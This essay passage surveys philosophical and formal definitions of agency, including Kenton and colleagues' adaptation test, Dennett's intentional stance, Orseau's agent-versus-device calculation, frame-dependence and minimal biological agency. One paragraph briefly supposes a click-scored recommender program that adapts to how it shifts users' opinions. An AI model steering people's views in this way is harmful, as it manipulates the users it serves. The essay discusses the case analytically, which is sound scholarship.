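Richard Taylor, who also denied that dissolving zinc is up to the acid, objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the definitions cover far too much. He noted that since "behaviour" includes any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, a perfectly static object behaves whenever the things around it move. The stone therefore behaves as the stream flows past it. Rosenblueth and colleagues had admitted that the word was too broad to be useful without further divisions, but their next division is also loose. They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation" in space or time with something else. Taylor remarks that they never define "correlation" and takes it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. A wind-up toy car that runs across the floor and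 stops against a wall then has a goal, because it supplies its own energy and ends up in a definite relation to the wall.

The word "directed" is supposed to exclude the toy car. But Rosenblueth and colleagues say only that purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and they concede that this is vague. They defend the concept of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. They call it a physiological fact that a woman who lifts a glass to drink selects the purpose and not the particular muscle contractions. That may well be true, but nobody discovers it by comparing her inputs with her outputs. Their best evidence that purposes are real comes from people's awareness of their own actions, which doesn't help to show that a torpedo has a purpose.

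Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. *The Things We Do* quotes an example from the reply in which a car chases a man. The car may have a driver or may be guiding itself. If it turns whenever the man turns, an observer will describe the chase the same way in either case, so it seems arbitrary to say that only one chase has a purpose.

When the two pressed Taylor for his own account of purpose, he explained it by desires and beliefs, using both words broadly. If a chair collapses under a man, for instance, we can say he believed it would hold him even if he had never thought about it. On this account, the torpedo does not act purposefully. But the account also brings back the requirement that made the standard conception seem too strict for simple organisms.

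Another way to tell the two cars apart is to change the result of catching the man. Suppose he is carrying a bomb that will go off on impact. A driver who learns this will brake, but the self-guided car will keep turning whenever the man turns, because its steering, unlike the driver's, depends only on where he is and not on what the chase will bring about.

### A mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, use this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Their first example is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably set a different price. This *adaptation to consequences* is a stricter condition than selective response. The thermostat's output changes many times a day, but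 the rule that links temperature to output stays the same.

The definition also clarifies reading (d), on which an agent selects a trajectory because of what it contains. The woman with the cat keeps the door shut because the cat would run out. If the door led to a walled yard instead of the street, and she knew it, she would open the door.

The main illustration is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, and with probability 0.25 the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A mouse that goes right gets the cheese if it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

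0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Going left succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. If an experimenter changes how slippery the ice is or where the cheese usually is, the better choice changes too.

| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
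| 0.75 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

In general, let *p* be the chance that the mouse ends up where it meant to go and *q* the chance that the cheese is on the right. The advantage of choosing right over left is then (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), which is 0.4 in the first row. It changes sign whenever *p* or *q* crosses one half, and the two changes cancel if both do. At *p* = 0.5 it is zero, because the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up.

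Watching the mouse run right a hundred times doesn't show that it is an agent, because a clockwork mouse that always turns right would do equally well. The two behave differently only after the experimenter moves the cheese, and only if a real mouse can find out that she has moved it. If she moves it once, in secret, either mouse will run right and miss it. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish interventions that come before a system settles on its policy from those that come after. To test the mouse, the experimenter would put it in the maze repeatedly, with the cheese usually on the left, and wait for its habits to settle. Only a real mouse would learn to go left.

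Further experiments can show what the mouse is after. Suppose the experimenter carries it to a random square, whichever way it heads. Its direction then has no effect, so if the mouse was choosing its direction to get the cheese, it should stop adjusting to where the cheese usually is. If it keeps adjusting, something else explains the change, perhaps a smell that turns its head. The experimenter could instead give the mouse cheese whichever square it reaches. It should then stop adjusting to how slippery the ice is, which would show that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

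Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure based on such experiments correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them. They also show that it finds no agents in a plain chain of causes, where one thing affects a second and the second affects a third. The main proof assumes that every agent picks the best policy and never switches between equally good policies without a reason. Real mice and people don't behave like this, so the proof supports the experiments as a test for ideal agents. Experimenters have to allow for mistakes, boredom and slow learning in real ones.

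### A rock, a liver and a rewired heater

Suppose a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as an engineered plug would. But if the pipe were wider, water would flow around the rock and the rock wouldn't change, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They use the same example against a rival definition by Orseau and colleagues, which is based on how much a goal helps to compress a description of what a system actually does. That definition might count the rock as an agent.

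The test also deals with several earlier cases. Filan's liver raises his bank balance, but it would go on working as before if his employer started to fine him for being healthy, so it is not aiming at the bank balance. Likewise, the radioactive atom wired to a bomb would decay at the same rate if it were wired to a doorbell. The prisoner who threw herself at a bolted door is an agent on this test, because she would have tried something else if she had known about the bolt.

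Kenton and colleagues also use adaptation to distinguish influence that a system aims at from influence that is a side effect. Their example is a program that recommends content and is scored on predicted clicks. Its recommendations may change users' opinions. If the predictions come from a model fitted to past users' behaviour, a change in how people react to the content would change the model and therefore the recommendations. The program would then be adapting to how it influences people, so its effect on their opinions would be goal-directed. If the predictions come from a source that such a change wouldn't affect, the same shift in opinion could be a side effect.

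The climber whose hand slipped is a harder case. His hand loosened because he realised that letting go would free him of the other man's weight. If he had known that a second rope would hold the man, the thought wouldn't have unnerved him, and his hand would have stayed closed. The slip therefore depends on its expected consequences, as a decision would, but it still isn't an action. Trying a wider range of changes helps, because if the rope had stuck to his glove, only a calm killer who meant to let go would have dealt with it. The test needs varied changes because one successful adaptation may be a coincidence.

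Kenton and colleagues imagine a thermostat whose heater now cools the room instead of warming it. At 19 degrees the strip closes the contact as usual. Cold air comes out, and the room drops to 18 degrees and then to 17. The contact stays closed because the strip never warms up enough to open it. The correction has turned into positive feedback, but the thermostat doesn't change how it responds, so by their definition it is not an agent.

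This verdict depends on describing the thermostat's behaviour as a rule. An observer who recorded only how long the heating ran each evening might think the thermostat adapts, because if someone swapped the heater for one half as powerful, the heating would run for an hour instead of half an hour. But in the experiment that removes an action's effects, the heater is disconnected, and the thermostat would still close its contact in cold weather and open it in warm weather, so it responds to temperature whether or not its response achieves anything.

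A trained computer program can fail in the same way. In *reinforcement learning*, a training procedure adjusts a program's policy according to the rewards its actions bring, and the policy usually stays fixed once training ends. If a program has learned to run right for a reward and someone then moves the reward to the left, the program will keep running right. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a policy is generally not an agent, however well it performs, but that the training process that produced it is.

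### Has the agency moved to the designer?

If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have made a thermostat that switched it on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore hold that a thermostat *together with the process that created it* passes their test. They admit that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an important insight that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

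Pairing a thermostat with its designers seems to change the subject. A plumber who blocks a pipe with a rock would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together also pass the test. So do a bottle cap with its manufacturer and a speed bump with the town planners. In each case, the people do all the adapting. The designers can respond to a new kind of heater without the thermostat, but the thermostat can't respond to one without them. Hornborg would say that the designers were the agents all along, and here he would be right.

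The point about creation processes is more interesting when no person does the adapting, as in reinforcement learning. The training procedure adjusts the policy without anyone noticing that the reward has changed. The engineers who wrote the procedure may not know what the program has learned, and the finished policy can't change. The adaptation happens during training, so someone who studied only the engineers and the finished program would miss it. This matters in practice because a frozen policy will keep behaving the same way in new conditions, while further training in those conditions may change its behavior.

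Evolution is a difficult case for the adaptation test. If sugar became poisonous, a single bacterium would probably keep swimming towards it, just as the thermostat keeps switching on a heater that cools. Over many generations, bacteria that avoided sugar would leave more descendants, and the lineage's way of responding would change. A bacterium together with its evolutionary history therefore seems to pass the test for the same reason as a policy together with its training. But Okasha writes that Darwinism forces us to reject the idea that evolution itself is goal-directed, even though its products may be. Natural selection has no target and only retains what has already worked. Much the same is true of a training procedure that reinforces whatever brought a reward. Anyone who counts the training as an agent but not evolution needs to find a difference between them, and the adaptation test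 alone doesn't supply one.

Timing is also a problem. The designers of an old thermostat may be dead when an electrician rewires the heater, so what they would have done makes no difference to what happens in the room. Including them explains why the thermostat's rule suited the original heater, but it doesn't give the room anything that will respond to the rewired one.

### Which changes, and how quickly?

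The test also depends on which variables a researcher includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if she leaves a decision out of her model, the procedure will label the decision's immediate effects as decisions instead. Suppose she records the width of the pipe and the size of the rock, but leaves out the plumber who chooses the rock. Across many pipes, wider ones contain bigger rocks, so the size of the rock looks like a decision. The experiment correctly detects adaptation but attributes it to the rock instead of the plumber. Empowerment had a similar problem, since the modeller had to say in advance which variable was the action, but here experiments on how policies change can at least expose some wrong answers.

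Even with the right variables, the procedure can fail in two other ways. If a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It can also miss an agent completely. This can happen when a woman's choice affects a man's reward but not her own, while his choice affects both rewards. Her choice alone can't change her reward, but she might change it by letting him know her policy in advance, because he would adjust his own policy in response. The proofs rule out such strategies, so the procedure can classify her choice as chance. Kenton and colleagues leave both problems for future work.

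MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same researchers, later replaced the yes-or-no verdict with several dimensions. Influence and adaptation are separate dimensions, as is the range of options open to a system. Adaptation can be fast or slow. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. Adaptation can also be more or less effective, which they suggest measuring by comparing the agent's performance with and without the adaptation, and it can cover a wider or narrower range of changes. On this scheme a thermostat is less agentic than a fish, which is less agentic than a person, whereas *Discovering Agents* did not count the thermostat alone as an agent at all.

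The range of changes a system can cope with matters because it is easy to build one that copes with a single change. Suppose a manufacturer adds a part that checks the strip ten minutes after the heater comes on, and reverses the thermostat's rule if the strip has got colder. The thermostat would then cope with a heater that cools, but it would still fail if someone moved the heater to another room or put a candle under the strip. A person could cope with all of these changes once she understood what had happened, and with many others that nobody had prepared her for.

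The extra part also makes it harder to say what counts as a change of policy. We could describe the improved thermostat as changing its rule when the heater changes, or as following one longer rule that covers both kinds of heater. The same question arises for language models, which can learn some things from the prompt, as MacDermott and colleagues note. A model's internal settings may stay fixed while its answers adjust to what a user has just told it about the effects of its actions. Kenton and colleagues were right to say only that frozen policies *in general* don't adapt, because a frozen policy can include ways of responding to information about its own effects.

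How a system does this may matter more than whether we call it a new rule. MacDermott and colleagues announce a result showing that adaptation requires an agent to have a causal model, an internal representation of what affects what. Such a result must concern adaptation to many changes, since the improved thermostat needs only one extra part to adapt to a single change. If it holds for a wide range of changes, an experimenter who watches a system cope with many unfamiliar ones can infer something about its internal workings, which Filan thought a good definition of an optimiser had to mention.

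## Is agency in the system or in our description of it?

Whether a thermostat adapts depends partly on how we describe it, including whether we count its designers as part of the system. In *True Believers*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) held that whether a thing has beliefs and goals also depends partly on how we describe it. On his account, it has them if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent.

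### Predicting a thing by treating it as rational

Dennett describes three ways of predicting behaviour. Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts from the laws of physics and what a thing is made of, as a cook does with a pot left on the burner. Someone taking the *design stance* assumes that the thing will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if the clock is filled with liquid helium, they need the physical stance to predict what it will do. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then expect it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

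People do this with one another all the time. The rules of chess usually allow many moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, so a player who assumes her opponent wants to win can ignore the rest. Dennett thinks the method also works on mammals, spiders and even clams, which stay shut for as long as they "believe" danger is near. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground, but that a pump owner can trick it into taking another path. Dennett accepts that the method works here too, at least a little.

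If lightning qualifies, it is hard to see what doesn't. Dennett supposes that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, as this one does. He rules it out because everyone already knew it would stay put, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. The stone in the stream fails for the same reason. We can say that it wants to block the water, but we can already predict from its weight and shape that it will stay there until a flood moves it.

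The thermostat is only just above this limit. Someone who knows nothing about metal strips can predict it by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees, but an engineer doesn't need to. Its "beliefs" also have very little content, because nothing inside it makes its states about heat. The same control mechanism connected to a water tank or a train would regulate the water level or the speed instead. Dennett imagines adding to it bit by bit, until it can see people shivering, choose and buy its own fuel, and work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job without reorganising it, and eventually he would say that it has beliefs about this room. So although his criterion is stated only in terms of prediction, it limits what the inside of a believer can be like.

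If the engineer doesn't need the intentional stance for thermostats, a clever enough observer wouldn't need it for people. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who can predict everything we do from the movements of particles. Dennett thinks we would still have beliefs when these Martians looked at us. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares by telephone, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers, but he could have placed the order with countless other movements and the market would have reacted in the same way. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. Whether the stance works is an objective matter, even though anyone is free not to take it.

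Dennett had defended this position before, but he had also written more cautiously. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes an earlier passage in which he counts some computers as intentional systems while setting aside whether they really have beliefs. A critic could accept that and still deny that a computer is an agent. *True Believers* rules out this response because it holds that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs.

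### Agent or device?

*True Believers* doesn't say how useful the stance has to be. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the question into a calculation by comparing two descriptions of the same behaviour. A *device* description links inputs directly to outputs, such as "if the temperature is below the set point, start heating". An *agent* description names a goal, such as "keep the temperature close to the set point".

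A thermostat is a borderline case because describing it by its goal is about as simple as describing its mechanism. For a falling stone, "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its path, while Newton's laws predict it. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only maps positions to moves, but "it wants to win" is much shorter than a direct description of that map, which would have to list a huge number of apparently arbitrary values.

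The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Let *M*_d be the average probability that the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and let *M*_g be the average for the agent descriptions. The two sets start with a probability of one half each, so

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_d + *M*_g).

In a made-up example, if the behaviour has a probability of 0.001 under the device descriptions and 0.01 under the agent descriptions, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.01/0.011, or about 0.91.

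Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle responds only to its last move and to the kind of cell in front of it. There are four moves and six kinds of cell, so it can be in 24 situations. A rule gives one move for each, which allows 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, different rules. As an agent, it has one of four goals, each of them a balloon, and usually takes the best step towards it. Both kinds of description allow for occasional departures from the rule or the best step. Converted into odds, some of the results were:

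| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | Agent | About 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

A triangle that followed the walls was also classified as a device. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains its path without any goal, though an observer might say that it wanted to avoid walls.

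The odds measure the strength of the evidence, not how much agency the triangle has. The roundabout trip to the blue balloon gave better odds than the direct trip to the magenta one, but taking a roundabout route doesn't make something more of an agent. The method also always selects one of the two kinds of description, even when neither explains anything, as with the random path. If we had given each of the four directions a probability of one quarter at every step, we would have predicted that path about 20 times better than the device descriptions did.

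In the most revealing test, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for another. When the agent descriptions allowed for changes of goal, the odds were about 700 trillion to 1 that the triangle was an agent. When they were limited to a single fixed goal, the odds were about a trillion to 1 that it was a device. The triangle took the same path in both cases, and only the list of hypotheses differed. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence. They call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge, and their subtitle is *A Relative Definition of Agency*.

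### What a single path can't show

Kenton and colleagues have two objections to this method. First, it works poorly when a system can do only a few things. If a mouse can only go left or right, "it goes right" is already as short as any description of its goal. Second, the method uses only what a system actually does, so it can count accidental success as agency, as with the rock that happened to fit the pipe.

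The grid experiments illustrate the second objection because the simulator lets the experimenter make the triangle follow any sequence of moves. The triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon could have been following a fixed list of moves without sensing the balloon, like Frankfurt's spider with strings tied to its legs. The path and the odds would have been the same. But if the experimenter had moved the balloon, a triangle following the list would have ended up in an empty cell.

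A defender can answer that we should watch the triangle on many different grids, where a fixed list would soon fail. This helps, but even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour doesn't settle what its goal is. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs, and who asks whether those responses are the best way to achieve some goal in some environment the system might "believe" it is in. They prove that at least one such goal and environment can be found for every system, though the description may be trivial. For instance, if the goal is something that will happen whatever the system does, every response is equally good.

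They also prove that for any system that doesn't behave randomly, there is a goal and an environment for which its behaviour is the *only* best response. Dennett's lectern is the simplest example, since staying put is the only way to succeed at staying put. Because even the lectern has a goal that fits its behaviour perfectly, we can't exclude it without a reason to take some goals more seriously than others. McGregor and colleagues think it is a strength of their theory that several descriptions can fit one system. They see both whether to take the intentional stance and how to apply it as choices. They leave open whether a system that behaves *as if* it were an agent must meet further conditions to be a true one.

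### Four choices about one thermostat

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices of this kind. They start from four conditions, largely taken from earlier work by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They say we have to make a further choice before we can decide whether a system meets any of these conditions, and they call the whole set of choices a *reference frame*.

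We can draw a thermostat's *boundary* around the box on the wall, in which case its output is the closing of an electrical contact. If we include the heater, the output is heat, and if we include the whole room, the cold weather outside becomes part of the input. People have movable boundaries too. Abel and colleagues mention Niels Bohr's example of someone holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on how they use it.

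Whether the thermostat is the *source of its actions* depends on which causes we include in our model. If the model includes the room's temperature, the cold makes the contact close. If we leave the temperature out, nothing in the model makes it close, and the action seems to start in the thermostat. Rovelli's agents depend on omitted physical links in the same way.

A thermostat's goal might be to keep the room near 20 degrees, to keep its own metal strip near 20 degrees, or just to close the contact in the cold. Even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output can be said to have the goal of giving that output. The goal we identify also depends on which variables we include in the model. Suppose a woman turns the dial because she wants to be comfortable. If a researcher leaves her comfort out of the model, Kenton and colleagues' procedure will label the room temperature as her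 goal.

Finally, whether the thermostat *adapts* depends on whether we count changes in its output or only changes in its rule. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system adapts to something, and that what matters is what that is.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Their examples show that the verdict on agency changes with the choice, but not that all choices are equally good. They offer a philosophical argument rather than a proof, and they say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

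Some of the choices also seem harmless. If we move the boundary, we are asking about a different thing. A car weighs more with its driver inside, but that doesn't make weight a matter of point of view. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone. But the choice about adaptation looks much like a choice between two meanings of a word. Once we say whether we mean a change of output or a change of rule, there is nothing left to disagree about. The source of an action and the goal are harder, because people can agree on what those words mean and still get different answers from different models.

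### Is agency relative in the way velocity is?

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Brett Kagan and colleagues object that this view "makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a related problem about boundaries. If an outside agent must separate a system from its surroundings, then something else must separate that agent from its own surroundings, and so on without end.

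A frame doesn't have to be somebody's point of view, as both objections assume. If a passenger walks at 1 metre per second towards the front of a train moving at 30 metres per second, her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Both velocities would be the same if nobody measured them. Similarly, once we have a list of variables and a way of setting each one, experiments can establish whether a change to the heater changes the thermostat's rule. The answer doesn't depend on anyone adopting that list, so we don't need an endless series of agents to draw boundaries around one another.

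Tsiokos takes this position. In his theory, difference-making depends on what we count as outside the system, how far ahead we look, and other choices. He treats these choices as part of specifying what we are studying and compares systems only when the choices match.

The influence definition is relative in this harmless way. In the invented numbers used earlier, the stone raised the chance that the meadow floods this winter from 1 per cent to 60 per cent. If we treat winters as independent, the chance of at least one flood in the next 500 winters is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent, without the stone and practically 100 per cent with it. The stone's influence shrinks from 59 percentage points to less than one only because we are looking further ahead. The two figures don't conflict, and anyone who knows the yearly chances can work out both.

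But agency differs from velocity. Physicists have a formula for converting velocities from one frame to another, and they can identify facts that hold in all frames, such as whether the passenger bumps into the refreshments trolley. Nobody has a general formula for converting goals or sources of action between frames, and Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined frames precisely enough for anyone to look for one.

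The other difference is that we often ask whether something is an agent without specifying a frame, but we rarely ask about velocity that way. If influence in *some* frame is enough, then everything is an agent, by the stone argument. Requiring influence in *every* frame would mean that nothing is an agent, because nothing a person does will show up in a description that records only the positions of galaxies next year. A yes-or-no definition therefore has to give some frames priority over others.

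### Better and worse frames

Some frames are worse than others, whoever uses them. Kenton and colleagues advise researchers to choose variables they can measure and set. Each variable's possible values should cover every outcome without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. For example, "the room is warm" and "the room is at 21 degrees" shouldn't be separate variables, because nobody could make the second true and the first false. These rules exclude badly constructed frames but leave many good ones. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the coarseness of the variables may still affect whether their method finds an agent.

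Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a standard for attributing goals. He thinks we may describe behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires only when this unites episodes that otherwise have little in common, which he calls the *unity condition*. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That one sentence covers all the behaviour, so we don't need to add that the creature wants food. Now suppose another animal digs for food, chases it or steals it, prompted by different sights and smells. The situations have in common only that the animal can do something in each of them to get food, and its movements only that they tend to succeed. If we didn't mention the goal, we would have to list the behaviours as unconnected reflexes.

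The animal might also snap by mistake at a piece of bark that looks like a fly, when no movement would get it food. Bennett therefore includes situations that are relevantly similar, given the animal's senses, to ones in which it could get food.

The thermostat fails the unity condition because one rule about temperature covers everything it does. The stone and the triangle that followed walls also fail. AlphaGo's policy network seems to pass, since its moves have little in common except that they help it win. But frozen policies in general fail the adaptation test, so the same program can meet one reasonable standard and fail another.

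The unity condition has an advantage over a test of usefulness because it doesn't depend on what the observer knows. The engineer and a person who knows nothing about thermostats should reach the same verdict about the one on the wall. Nozick's Martians could predict the stockbroker's every movement and still find no simple physical property shared by all the ways of ordering shares. This is the pattern Dennett accused them of missing, and Bennett thinks Dennett should have made it an explicit requirement instead of talking about a "stance" that we are free to adopt. Bennett grants that unity comes in degrees and allows borderline cases, but he thinks some things clearly fail the condition.

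Some critics want more than a pattern in behaviour before they call a system an agent. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes a critic who accepts that it is useful to talk as if AI systems were agents, but insists that they are really just mechanisms. The paper replies that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of such talk is at least good evidence of real agency. The critic can still look for further evidence inside the system.

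Kagan and colleagues think we have to look inside the system, because behaviour can mislead us. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and a system may imitate an agent without working like one. Knowing the mechanism helps with both problems. If we open up the triangle and find a fixed list of moves, we know what it will do when the balloon moves, without having to move the balloon.

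*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) makes this kind of inspection precise. A researcher checks whether the system's physical workings, rather than just its predicted behavior, are consistent with its being a rational agent. This requires that its internal states can stand for beliefs about things it can't observe directly, and that it acts in the best way given those beliefs and a goal. But looking inside still requires interpretation. McGregor and colleagues report that the formal conditions for a similar reading of internal states as beliefs are fairly weak, and that when one reading fits, others do too.

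We can describe even a thermostat's internal states in more than one way. Between 19 and 21 degrees, its contact may be open or closed, depending on which limit the temperature reached last. If we count the contact's position as an internal state, the thermostat has a simple memory, but if we record only the temperature and the heating, it seems to have none. Kagan and colleagues give on/off thermostats as an example of systems without memory, but they put "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch only fully on or off, in the next class up.

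Dennett and Jonathan Bennett disagree about whether a complete account of a system's behaviour and mechanism would be enough to determine if it has desires. According to Bennett, Dennett holds that a machine has desires only because of what its owners want it for, and that an animal has them only because of what evolution selected its features for. Bennett objects that people explained animals' behaviour by their wants for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. He thinks whether an animal has desires depends on how it behaves, and would behave, in different surroundings, regardless of what made it that way.

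## What does a bacterium have that a thermostat lacks?

A thermostat keeps a room warm but does nothing to keep itself going. A bacterium builds its own sensors, motors and outer membrane from what it takes in, and it dies if it takes in too little. Several philosophers and biologists think this is why the bacterium is an agent and the thermostat isn't. In their view, an agent needs a *norm of its own*, a standard of success or failure that comes from how the system is organised. If they are right, we can identify the bacterium's goals without relying on a designer's purpose or an observer's choice of description.

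Biologists have widely accepted models of replication and metabolism but not of agency, according to the John Templeton Foundation (2023). The foundation describes a film that the biologist David Rogers made in the late 1950s, in which a neutrophil, a human immune cell, follows a zigzagging bacterium between red blood cells and engulfs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people also see beliefs and desires in the movements of animated objects, so the film's resemblance to a chase is weak evidence that the neutrophil is an agent.

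### Three conditions

A well-known artificial intelligence textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. By this definition, a bacterium and a thermostat are both agents. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), object that such definitions use words like "perceive" and "act" without explaining them. They start from the loose idea of a system that does something by itself, according to some norm, in some environment. From this they draw three conditions that together define what they call *minimal agency*.

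The *individuality* condition requires the system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. The parts of a clock are physically joined, but what counts as part of the clock still depends on what people use it for. The philosopher Hans Jonas said that an organism has an identity of its own, whereas an artefact has only the identity people give it.

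The *interactional asymmetry* condition requires the system to be the source of changes in its *coupling* with the environment, meaning the way the two affect each other. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde considered defining the source as whatever powers the interaction, but the soaring bird described earlier steers while the wind supplies the energy. They then considered defining the agent as the centre of influence in a course of events, as shown by statistical measures of what predicts what, which is close to the influence definition. Their counterexample compares a woman who dives off a cliff into the sea with another who falls. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents except for a split second at the start, so the statistics would hardly differ unless someone had recorded a large number of nearly identical dives and falls.

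Their solution is to look at who changes the terms of the interaction. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of the environment, and *Q* all the conditions that govern how they affect each other:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*.

The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. The third is not, because in it the system's own state changes one of the conditions, *p*, during some interval *T*. The diver's muscles take her from standing on solid ground to falling freely, after which gravity pulls her down. The equation covers only the interval of the jump, so it doesn't require her to control her fall.

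The *normativity* condition requires the system to make these changes in line with a norm of its own. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's body and changes how the body interacts with things, but it isn't an action. Barandiaran and his co-authors think this is because the tremor isn't guided by any norm that the person generates. An action can succeed or fail at meeting a norm, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity.

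The table gives their verdicts on five cases, followed by the verdicts that their conditions seem to imply for the stone and the thermostat.

| Case | Individual? | Source of the change? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
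| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stone in a stream | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Arguably | No | No |

### The bacterium, the thermostat and the stone

The common gut bacterium *E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When some turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles to face a new, random direction. The cell tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, which its chemistry detects by comparing the concentration now with that of a few seconds ago, but it can't steer towards the sugar.

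A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose a cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and each run is equally likely to go up or down the sugar gradient. If runs last two seconds on the way up and one second on the way down, the cell's average progress per run is

½ × 40 − ½ × 20 = 10 micrometres up the gradient.

The cell has no record of where it is. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, it senses just a single intensity that rises or falls, and only the observer has a map of the sugar.

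This bacterium meets all three conditions. Its chemical reactions make the membrane that holds those reactions together, so it marks itself off as an individual. It changes how often its flagella reverse, which changes what it will encounter next. The sugar feeds the reactions that build the flagella, so how well the bacterium swims affects whether it survives.

The thermostat fails the individuality condition. Barandiaran and colleagues define an individual as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The thermostat's metal strip doesn't depend on the contact or the dial in this way, and would still bend with the temperature if removed from the device. The thermostat also fails the normativity condition. A householder chose 20 degrees, and nothing happens to the thermostat if the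 room stays at 12. It may meet the asymmetry condition, because closing the contact changes how the room gains heat. That depends on whether we treat the contact as a condition on the coupling or as another variable, which Barandiaran and colleagues concede is often the modeller's choice.

The stone fails all three. It has a much clearer edge than a bacterial colony, but it keeps that edge without any activity, because its minerals hold together. The stone did change the conditions under which the water flows when it rolled into the stream, but gravity and the slope caused that, and nothing in the stone will change them again. It has no processes that the water could help or harm.

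This account picks out different systems from the adaptation test, because a system can have its own norms with little ability to adapt, and vice versa. A single bacterium probably does no better on that test than the thermostat, but only the bacterium is harmed when its fixed policy stops working. A reinforcement learning procedure changes the policy when the rewards change, but it isn't harmed if the policy does badly.

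### From self-maintenance to norms

In *Biological Autonomy* (2015), the philosophers of biology Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio give the best-developed explanation of why a system would gain a norm by keeping itself going. They start from *constraints*, which are structures that channel a process without being used up by it. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and is still there afterwards, but it eventually breaks down and the cell has to make another. Every constraint therefore works on a short timescale, and something must replace it on a longer one.

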